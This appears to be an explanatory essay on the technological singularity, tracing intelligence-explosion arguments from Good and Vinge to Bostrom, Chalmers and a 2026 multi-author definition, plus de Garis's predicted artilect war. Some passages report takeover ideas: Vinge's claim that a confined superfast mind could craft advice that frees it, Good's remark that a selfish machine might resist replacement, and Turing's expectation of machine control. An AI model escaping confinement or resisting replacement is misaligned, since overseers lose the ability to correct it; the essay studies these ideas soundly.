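# The Technological Singularity: The Intelligence-Explosion Argument and the Predicted Artilect War

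## What are the singularity, the intelligence explosion and the artilect?

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine-driven progress becomes too fast for people to understand or control. Most versions of the idea rest on artificial intelligence (AI). Once machines can do the work of designing machines, each design could help to produce a better one. Writers call the resulting rapid rise in machine intelligence an intelligence explosion. It is expected to produce superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. The mathematician I. J. Good described the process in 1965 and called such an intellect an "ultraintelligent machine". The AI researcher Hugo de Garis later predicted that humanity will fight a war over whether to build such machines.

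In 2026, the heads of AI companies disagree about whether the singularity has happened. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published a speech in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) in which he told an International Monetary Fund meeting that the singularity had begun. In December, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reported a podcast on which Altman said humanity was only "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders pointed out that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold. Nobody can check these claims until the speakers say which singularity they mean.

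### Three senses of the word

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) listed nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature and sorted most of the usage into three groups: accelerating change, a prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had drawn much the same division in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded. For each group, he separated a modest core claim from a much stronger one, and the real disagreement is often about what the stronger claim adds.

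Accelerating change is the idea that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the next fifty years will bring far more change than the last fifty. The strong version adds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, and that forecasters can therefore predict the dates of future inventions, including AI. Its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. An exponential curve has no special point, however, because something that doubles every two years does so before and after any given date. In this sense, "the singularity" can only mean the time when the level of technology, or the amount of change in a year, becomes too much for the people living through it.

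The idea of the singularity as a prediction horizon comes from Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who made the term popular. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained the word by analogy with mathematics and physics. In mathematics, he said, a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, though nothing need become infinite there. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. On this view, the important event is the arrival of minds greater than human ones, however long that takes and whether they are computers or people with enhanced brains.

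Yudkowsky illustrated the strong form of the horizon claim with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. He argued that a person would have to play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move, and that a future made by superhuman minds is absolutely unpredictable for the same reason. This seems too strong, because a spectator who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still be fairly sure that it will win. People can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. Vinge claimed only that the future after the singularity is less predictable than what came before.

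The intelligence-explosion argument starts from the fact that human intelligence has produced all technology so far. If technology can produce greater intelligence, the output of this process becomes an input, creating a feedback loop. In Yudkowsky's strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement led to only 0.9 others, the process would die out after about ten improvements. At 1.1, it would keep growing until something outside the loop stopped it. Writers differ on how long the change would take. Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, lasting years and perhaps without a clear beginning or end, from a hard takeoff that might be over in less than 100 hours.

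The three core claims are compatible, but Yudkowsky argued that their strong versions tend to contradict each other. Someone who extends today's curve of computing progress to 2099 assumes that superhuman minds will neither make the future unpredictable nor change the curve. That amounts to a forecast that no intelligence explosion will happen, at least in the strong sense. So decades of smooth progress in computer chips, which advocates of accelerating change cite as their main evidence, do little by themselves to support the feedback loop Good described.

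### The mathematical singularity

Mathematicians were the first to use the word "singularity." The function 1/x has a singularity at x = 0 because its magnitude grows without limit as x approaches zero. Similarly, a growth model has a finite-time singularity when the quantity it describes grows without limit as a fixed date approaches. Exponential growth has no such singularity because its doubling time is constant, so the quantity is still finite at any given date. To reach infinity by a fixed date, a quantity must double faster and faster.

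The most famous example has nothing to do with computers. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted them to the formula

N = K / τᵏ

where N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until a critical date. The best fit gave K as about 179 billion and k as 0.99, and put the critical date in late 2026, with a margin of five and a half years either way. Because k is so close to 1, halving the time left roughly doubles the population. Each doubling therefore uses up about half of the time that remains, and an endless series of doublings fits in before the date. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gave the result in plain numbers: a doubling about every 30 years in 1960, every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. With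 one year to go, the formula gives 179 billion people.

On the predicted day, 13 November 2026, a little over 8 billion people were alive. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, asked two scholars why the prediction had failed. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the model did not account for people choosing to have fewer children. The historian Alan MacEachern doubted that the 1960 team believed in a literal doomsday, and noted that the equation's projections had been fairly accurate until about 1993.

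That record is instructive for anyone reading a growth model of AI. A curve that rises to infinity fitted nearly two thousand years of data and forecast tolerably well for another three decades. It then failed, long before it came near infinity, because the behaviour behind it changed. Von Foerster and colleagues had even proposed a feedback loop to explain the growth. People who communicate can cooperate against nature, they argued, so a larger population lives better and grows faster. They presented the curve as a warning and went on to discuss ways of limiting births.

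Sandberg included "infinite progress" among his nine meanings of the singularity, but remarked that few people, if any, find it plausible. He treated a finite-time singularity as an idealisation that can describe growth well for a while, but must stop applying near the singularity, where something the model leaves out takes over. He also complained that the shared name had led critics to dismiss the technological singularity as physically impossible. That dismissal is too quick, since an intelligence explosion could reach an enormous but finite level before physical limits stopped it. An asymptote in a model also doesn't show that an intelligence explosion will happen, because the asymptote follows from the equation chosen, and whether AI research obeys that equation is a separate, empirical question.

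### Recursive self-improvement

The process that is supposed to drive an intelligence explosion is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps make better AI, which then helps more.

Training is the process by which an AI system acquires its abilities from data. Suppose that an AI system at a laboratory finds a training method that needs half the computing power for the same result. The laboratory spends its usual budget on the next system, which comes out more capable than the old method would have made it. This second system is also better at research, and it finds another way to reduce the computing power needed, which the first system missed. The laboratory uses that method to train a third system, and so on. Each system helps to make a different, later one rather than rewriting itself.

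The process would still be recursive if the laboratory's staff suggested the experiments, checked the results and decided what to train next, as long as AI did some of the improving. Many writers use the term more narrowly. Sanders, for instance, described a process that needs no human input, and Altman called that extreme "full RSI". The wider definition is useful because it makes recursion a matter of degree, so one can ask how much of the work AI does in a given year.

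The loop can also include hardware. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguished a software loop, in which AI improves algorithms and data, from two hardware loops, in which AI designs better chips and AI and robots build more of them. The loops run at different speeds. Training a leading system took about three months when they wrote, while getting a new chip technology into factories and printing a useful stock takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years. In a software intelligence explosion, the software loop alone drives the explosion, with the stock of computing hardware roughly fixed. If that loop proved too weak, the slower ones might still produce an explosion, though probably a less sudden one.

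Davidson and colleagues declined to set a threshold for how fast progress must be to count as an intelligence explosion, calling any choice fairly arbitrary. They also allowed for an explosion without continued acceleration, in which AI replaces human researchers and progress becomes much faster, then holds at the new pace. One can call this a weak form of the explosion premise, as opposed to the strong form, in which every advance arrives sooner than the one before. Self-improvement may produce neither. If the difficulty of finding new methods grows faster than the systems' ability to find them, self-improvement continues, but more and more slowly.

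### De Garis's vocabulary

Hugo de Garis, born in Sydney in 1947, spent the 1990s and 2000s trying to build artificial brains. He evolved neural networks, circuits loosely inspired by nerve cells, through repeated selection and random mutation. In his book *The Artilect War* (2005), he set out his fears about where such work would lead.

"Artilect" is de Garis's contraction of "artificial intellect" and means a machine vastly more intelligent than humans. In *The Artilect War*, a short conference paper with the same title as his book, he put the mental capacities of artilects at trillions of trillions of times the human level. That is far more than superintelligence requires, since a machine that comfortably outdid the best human experts in every field would already be superintelligent. But de Garis also used the word more loosely. In an early draft of the book, de Garis (2001) wrote of "early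 artilects" that clean houses and hold conversations. This loose usage matters to the question of which machines people are supposed to fight over.

De Garis expected humanity to divide into camps. Cosmists, from "cosmos", want to build artilects. They see creating a higher form of being as almost a religious duty, and they accept the risk that artilects might one day wipe out the human species. Terrans, from "terra" (earth), consider that risk intolerable and want to prevent artilects from being built. Terrans need not object to all AI. In the 2001 draft, they demand a ban above a certain level of intelligence, which would still allow useful household robots. Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. De Garis wavered over whether to count them as a separate camp or as a branch of the Cosmists. He thought the distinction would make little difference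 to the Terrans, since an advanced Cyborg would be as dangerous as any artilect.

The artilect war is the conflict he predicted between two human factions, the Cosmists and the Terrans, late in the twenty-first century. He reserved the term "species dominance war" for a war between humans and artilects, which he thought humans would have no chance of winning. He coined "gigadeath", meaning deaths in the billions, to describe the toll of the artilect war.

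The war de Garis predicted is not simply a consequence of the intelligence explosion. The technologies he listed as the way to artilects are mostly advances in hardware and brain science that human engineers would put to use, and none is a self-improving machine. The glossary of the 2001 draft does define the singularity much as Good's successors would, as the point when a machine redesigns itself better and faster than people can. But de Garis adds there that if machines went from the first signs of intelligence to that point in under about five years, the quarrel between the camps would probably not have time to become a war. A fast enough explosion could thus prevent the war he feared, while a slow rise might leave time for it. This leaves open how much of the prediction would survive if the explosion premise were false or true only in a weak form.

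## How has the argument been stated since the 1960s?

In the 1950s, two founders of computing, Alan Turing and John von Neumann, came close to the argument without quite making it. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a BBC radio talk, Turing (1951) said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas (Muehlhauser, 2012), lists the talk as an argument that takeover could come soon after machine intelligence. But Turing expected machines to outgrow people by learning, and he did not describe machines that design other machines or give a date. Von Neumann's remark is known only second-hand, from *John von Neumann*, an obituary by his friend Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology,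 which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as we know them. He did not say which of them had chosen the word "singularity", and the passage does not mention intelligent machines or give a date.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, supplied the missing mechanism. He first described it in a lecture at IBM, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Once engineers had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one. At that point, he argued, an "explosion" would clearly occur. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. Good thought this could lead to a utopia or to the extermination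 of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Good also said in the lecture that he suspected no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a critical size. If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because they would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He seems to have been too pessimistic about the critical size, since AI systems became useful while still failing at many things people do easily. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which put its arrival between about 1972 and 1989.

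*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) described a route to "explosive" development, which Good defined as progress far faster than any science had ever seen. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers who could do that could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, at many times the expense, and then one with that of a baby Newton for a little more money. They could then educate the machine, explain to it how it was built, and have it design a bigger and much cheaper successor. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

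Good mainly described one machine designing the next, but he noted in passing that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one. His solution was to let the machine improve itself, for example by becoming larger. He also thought that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would decide to connect themselves together.

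The most widely quoted version is Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It grew out of talks Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to his own note, reproduced in the flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

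Good left out a step that is easy to supply. If people can design the first ultraintelligent machine, and that machine is a better designer than people are, it should be able to design something better than itself. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) that Good also left the repetition implicit. The second machine designs a third, the third a fourth, and each is better at design than the one before. The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt Good's whole argument premise by premise.

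Even with those steps filled in, "unquestionably" is too strong. Good did not say how much better each machine would be than the last, how long it would take to build, or whether the improvements might shrink as they became harder to find. His definition also has a gap, because it compares the machine with any one person, while the first ultraintelligent machine would be designed by a large community using tools and knowledge built up over decades. A machine could be better than every member of that community and still be a worse designer than all of them together.

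Good's best-known conclusion is that people would never need to invent anything else once they had built such a machine, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is odd because it makes the machine itself the source of the method for controlling it. Good seems to have assumed that people might not find such a method unaided. He dropped the condition when he repeated the remark alongside his forecast that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. He had opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

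No ultraintelligent machine had been built by the end of the twentieth century. Good was more accurate about the design of the first one, which he expected to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Today's leading AI systems use neural networks. He declined to guess what later machines would look like, since ultraintelligent machines would design them on principles of their own.

### Solomonoff's artificial scientists

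Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, replaced Good's single designer with a community. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) lists seven milestones. The first was the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, where AI research began in earnest. The second was a general theory of problem solving, the third a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, and the fourth a machine that could read almost any English text and use what it read. The fifth was a machine with roughly human ability in fields such as mathematics and science. The sixth was a machine as capable as the whole computer science community, and the seventh was one many times more capable than that.

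Solomonoff called the self-improving machine a critical point, but reported that early attempts had been disappointing. The General Problem Solver, a program from the 1950s, had failed to improve its own methods, and a newer program called Eurisko had not found good rules of thumb for itself. His forecast of rapid growth depends on the price of computing and relies little on this kind of self-improvement. Training the first human-level machine would be expensive, but training the next would cost very little, because one machine could transfer its memory to another. In about ten years, people could build ten thousand copies, more than the several thousand people he thought were responsible for advances in the field.

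The feedback loop then runs through hardware. Computing costs were halving about every four years, and Solomonoff expected the halving time to fall to two years once artificial scientists were as numerous as human ones. The same money would then buy more artificial scientists, who would cut the cost faster still. His equations for this process reach infinity at a finite date, which he called the "infinity point". He did not trust them that far, because infinities in science usually show that the equations have stopped being valid. However, he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold.

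To convey what that would mean, Solomonoff listed inventions of the previous hundred years, from relativity and aeroplanes to fusion bombs and lasers, and asked the reader to imagine them all arriving in a single year. From his hardware figures, he estimated that this was about 51 years ahead, in 2036. He allowed forty years for the cost of ten thousand brain-sized computers to fall from $100 billion to $100 million, and another eleven for the loop to run. The general theory of problem solving was much harder to date, and he said it could take anywhere from one year to fifty.

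His version avoids the gap in Good's definition because it compares the machines with the whole community that does the research. In an afterthought, he suggested that matching that community might take less computing power than he had assumed. Human scientists cooperate through speech, a very narrow channel, while the parts of a large machine could share everything they knew in full detail.

### Vinge and the end of the human era

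Vernor Vinge cared less about how the growth worked than about what would follow it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making the same thirty-year prediction for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

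Vinge gave four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks and their users might "wake up", the links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates mainly on its steady progress. He also thought that enhancing people was probably easier than building an AI from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. His argument is therefore broader than Good's, because it could hold even if nobody ever built an ultraintelligent machine.

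In all four cases, the growth comes from minds that think better or faster than human ones. Vinge compared the change to the rise of humanity. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials much faster than we do would open a similar gap between themselves and us. They would have every reason to create still more intelligent minds, on a still shorter time scale. Vinge expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", in which developments that people had expected to take a million years might arrive within a century.

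Vinge credited Good with the central idea of the runaway but complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. The complaint fits Good's 1965 paper better than his 1959 lecture, which named extermination as one of two outcomes. But Vinge went further than Good in arguing that people could neither prevent the singularity nor contain it. He reasoned that automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure that someone else got them first. He also thought confinement would fail, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise helpful advice that would also set it free.

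Vinge called a mind that is merely faster than a human one "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be different in kind. He gave the example of a dog's mind run at very high speed, which might never arrive at a human insight even after a thousand years of a dog's experience.

Vinge, whose deadline is four years away, also said what the world would look like if he was wrong. Hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. The result would be some very powerful machines that never "woke up". Few writers on the subject have offered as clear a test, but continued hardware progress would not prove Vinge right, because hardware could improve for decades without producing a superhuman mind.

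### Moravec, Kurzweil and the trend lines

The roboticist Hans Moravec emphasized hardware. He estimated how much computing the human brain does and extended the trend in computer power to find when machines would match it. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge described, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that this would take ten to forty years. A minority thought that single neurons might compute far more than people generally believed, which could leave the machines of 1992 short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Moravec later wrote equations, much like Solomonoff's, in which AI labour speeds up the improvement of computers.

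Ray Kurzweil turned the trend into a general law. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), he argued that technological change is exponential and that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially. He therefore expected the twenty-first century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Within a few decades, machine intelligence would overtake human intelligence and lead to the singularity, a "rupture in the fabric of human history". In this account, the whole history of technology drives the process, rather than any single invention, and machines that design machines are only the latest stage.

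Kurzweil's two main dates have stayed the same for many years. He expects AI to match every human ability by 2029 and the singularity to follow in 2045, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). By then, Kurzweil says, people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the intelligence they have created. The publisher's description of his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, gives a smaller figure of a millionfold, through a direct connection between brains and AI. In both versions people become part of the superintelligence, whereas Good had expected a machine to far surpass human intelligence.

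It is less clear why 2045 should count as a singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* traces the name to the mathematical sense of the word, with the rate of progress as the function. But in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), Kurzweil argued that growth would remain finite, though extraordinarily large, and would look like a break only to people with today's limited minds. The "rupture" he described in 2001 therefore depends on the observer's perspective, and someone who chose a different level of progress would get a different year.

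### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the returns on intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the argument back to a single machine. His "seed AI" is a program that people design to understand and improve its own design. At first it would stop improving almost at once if left alone, so its programmers must help it. Eventually it makes improvements large enough to lead to others, and the intelligence explosion begins. Ord traced the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky's work of 2001.

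Later readers often interpreted Good in light of this picture. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues summarised Good as proposing that machines would one day be smart enough to "make themselves smarter", but Good's 1965 machine designs other machines. The difference affects how fast people expect machine intelligence to improve. A program that rewrites its own code might do so in hours, while a machine that designs a successor has to wait for someone to build or train it.

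Yudkowsky's more lasting contribution was to ask what would determine whether the process took off. *Intelligence explosion microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) identified the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment". Suppose that an AI uses its intelligence to find better algorithms or get faster computers, and becomes more intelligent as a result. It can then use its greater intelligence in the next round of improvements. Growth accelerates only if each round yields enough to make the next one bigger. Yudkowsky agreed with Anders Sandberg that people had written several formulas for sharp speed-ups in economic or technological growth, but had hardly tried to formalize Good's thesis. He conceded that the size of the returns was an open problem that depended on evidence, whereas Good had called the intelligence explosion unquestionable.

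The philosopher Nick Bostrom compressed the same question into a ratio in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. Doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress if recalcitrance stays the same, but leaves the rate unchanged if recalcitrance also doubles. Early on, human engineers supply nearly all of the effort. Bostrom calls the point after which the system itself supplies most of it the "crossover". From then on, every gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain, so growth accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as fast.

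Bostrom's formula separates the effort put into improving a machine from the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance. Earlier writers had not distinguished the two. One can agree with Good that machines will supply more and more of the design effort and still deny that there will be an explosion, because one expects the problems to get harder. The formula's weakness is that nobody has an independent way of measuring recalcitrance, so any speed of progress fits if one picks the right value after the event. Bostrom accordingly allowed that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take minutes or days, months or years, or decades or centuries.

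### The 2026 definition

By 2026, the idea had moved from the edge of AI research to its centre. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural-network research, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It defines an intelligence explosion as "a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress", in which advances that would otherwise take years happen in months or less.

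Chan and colleagues argue that as AI systems get better and faster at research and development, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that enlarge it again. Their work concentrated on software, the fastest of these feedback loops. If AI systems reached the level of expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, the computing power of a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands.

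The definition depends only on how much faster AI progresses than it otherwise would have. It doesn't require a machine that surpasses every human at everything, or a program that rewrites itself. Two years of advances in two months, or twelve times the usual pace, would clearly qualify. The boundary is still loose, because "years" and "months" cover a wide range, but people could in principle check whether a speedup of this size had happened. Chan and colleagues thought it had not, because the gains from automating AI research were still too small to trigger an explosion. That is hard to reconcile with Clark's statement in October that the singularity had begun, unless he was using the word in a different sense from the definition he signed.

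They gave no date for the explosion, but they expected AI systems to automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years.

| Statement | What drives the growth | What follows | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine designs better machines | Human intelligence falls far behind | More likely than not within the twentieth century |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Artificial scientists make computing cheaper, which pays for more of them | A research community at least 100 times as large | About 2036, on his hardware figures |
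| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman minds, by any of four routes | The old rules stop applying and the human era ends | 2005 to 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Exponential trends across all technology | People merge with AI and become vastly more intelligent | 2045 |
| Yudkowsky, 2013 | An AI reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent | An explosion, if the returns are high enough | None |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Design effort grows faster than the difficulty of improvement | Superintelligence, at a speed that depends on the difficulty | None of his own |
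| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | An automated research workforce improves AI, which enlarges the workforce | Years of AI progress in months or less | None, but most AI research automated within a few years |

The most visible change is that recent versions of the argument describe many AI systems doing the improving, possibly alongside people, rather than the single machine of Good and Yudkowsky. This is closer to what AI companies are trying to build. It also makes the argument easier to defend, because one no longer has to show that a single mind could outdo the whole field that created it. Solomonoff described such a workforce in 1985, long before the idea became standard, although his artificial scientists improve hardware rather than software.

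The move away from infinity is smaller than it looks, because hardly anyone forecast infinity as an event. It came from the equations and the borrowed word "singularity". Good meant progress faster than any science had seen, and Solomonoff and Kurzweil both backed away from the infinite. Chan and colleagues added a rough estimate of the acceleration's size, so the forecast can be shown to be wrong.

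Ord observed that recent mathematical models of the loop mostly track how efficiently AI systems run. In those models, AI systems come to need less computing power, so the same computers support more artificial researchers, but no researcher becomes cleverer. He called the result a "labour explosion" and noted that a model of an intelligence explosion was still missing. In Vinge's terms, a labour explosion produces only weak superhumanity. Chan and colleagues expect the automated workforce to become smarter as well as larger, but their definition would be met even without a strongly superhuman mind, let alone one of de Garis's artilects.

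## Does the conclusion follow from the premises?

Good argued from one ultraintelligent machine to an intelligence explosion in a single sentence. *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2010) breaks the argument into numbered steps, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails.

Chalmers distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", his name for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. In slightly simplified wording, the argument is:

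1. People will build human-level AI before long, unless a defeater intervenes.
2. Once human-level AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, unless a defeater intervenes.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, unless a defeater intervenes.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, unless a defeater intervenes.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which is much more cautious than Good or Vinge. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. Chalmers kept this definition narrow on purpose, because the conclusion would be trivially true if anything that prevents superintelligence counted as a defeater. Running out of good ideas is not a defeater under this definition, so someone who thinks that would happen to machine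 designers has to reject a premise.

The conclusion in the fourth line follows from the three premises, so the dispute is about whether those premises are true. Some are much more secure than others.

### Reaching human level and passing it

Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Chalmers measured intelligence only by what a system does, so the argument is hardly affected by the objection, from philosophers such as John Searle, that a simulated brain might not really understand anything. A machine that designed better machines without understanding them would still count as intelligent by this measure.

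Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a subtler problem with the evolutionary argument. Intelligence may evolve on only a tiny fraction of suitable planets. Wherever it did evolve, its possessors would still find that evolution had produced them, so they could not infer from their own existence that intelligence evolves easily. Chalmers took the point seriously in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries, and said the case should rest mainly on the argument from brain simulation.

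This premise has become easier to accept since then. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. In 2026, Chan and colleagues expected AI systems to automate most AI research within a few years.

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level system. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible. Neither is brain simulation, since a better simulation only copies the brain more accurately. Machine learning looks more promising, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The premise would fail if every method stalled at the human level, but it would be a strange coincidence if the limit fell just where evolution had got to in one species, and the premise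 requires only a system slightly more intelligent than humans.

### The proportionality thesis

The third premise has to bridge a much larger gap in intelligence, from AI+ to AI++. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ system, AI₁, and its creator, AI₀. Chalmers argued by induction that a system at least δ more intelligent than its creator can create a system at least δ more intelligent than itself. That successor can do the same, and enough of these steps add up to AI++.

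The argument works only if increases in intelligence keep bringing proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, an assumption Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. Under this thesis, a system 10% more intelligent than its designer can, for example, design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself.

Chalmers also described how the thesis might fail. A 10% gain might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on without end. Every system would be better than the one before, but the gains would add up to only 20%, or about 21.4% if each is compounded on the last. The table compares this with steady gains and with gains that shrink more slowly (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), starting from a level of 100.

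| Generations | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last | The nth gain is 10% divided by n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 | 124.8 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 | 133.0 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 | 155.3 |

Chalmers suggested, as an illustration, that a hundred times human intelligence might count as superintelligence. Steady 10% gains pass that mark in the 49th generation, while gains that halve each generation never reach 122. Growth in the last column has no limit, but intelligence takes more than 600 generations to double and about 6 × 10¹⁹ to grow a hundredfold. Shrinking gains therefore don't always impose a limit, but they can still make growth too slow to matter.

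Even steady gains don't guarantee that superintelligence comes soon. Forty-nine generations take about 12 years at three months each, but almost a century at two years each. To conclude that superintelligence would come "soon after" AI+, Chalmers had to assume separately that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because each increase has to be at least δ. That saves the proof, but the argument must then assume that systems will keep making increases that large. Chalmers accepted that this assumption was open to question, and thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it. He was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, though about seven of them rejected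 the singularity outright.

He did allow the thesis to be weaker than it first sounds. It only has to hold for one type of system that people can build, and for enough generations to reach AI++.

A teacher in Chalmers's audience at Berkeley offered a parody that shows how much the thesis contributes. In it, a superteacher is someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone would expect one, although the reasoning has the same form as Good's. Chalmers suggested that the parody fails because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because the capacity of the pupils' brains limits what they can learn. A defender of Good has to show that machine design is different. It differs in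 at least one relevant way, because a designer can give the next machine a larger or better "brain", whereas a teacher has to work with the pupils' existing brains.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Chalmers offered little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He remarked that small differences in people's design abilities seem to lead to large differences in what they design. He contrasted Turing, whose work led to the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance.

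The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes this example in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024). It comes from the beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, so it can't show that returns would stay high after dozens of generations. It also confuses intelligence with a talent for design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Talking only about design ability avoids this confusion, but Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, so he didn't pass an improved design ability on to them.

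These criticisms seem right, but they only remove a support for the thesis and do not show that it is false. Thorstad also had more general reasons to doubt it. He compared research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. He argued that using AI researchers wouldn't help in the long run, because they would face the same shortage of fish.

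The fishing comparison leaves out feedback. In recursive self-improvement, each catch would bring in more or better anglers, so catches need not shrink as fish become scarcer. Thorstad himself noted that many models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns.

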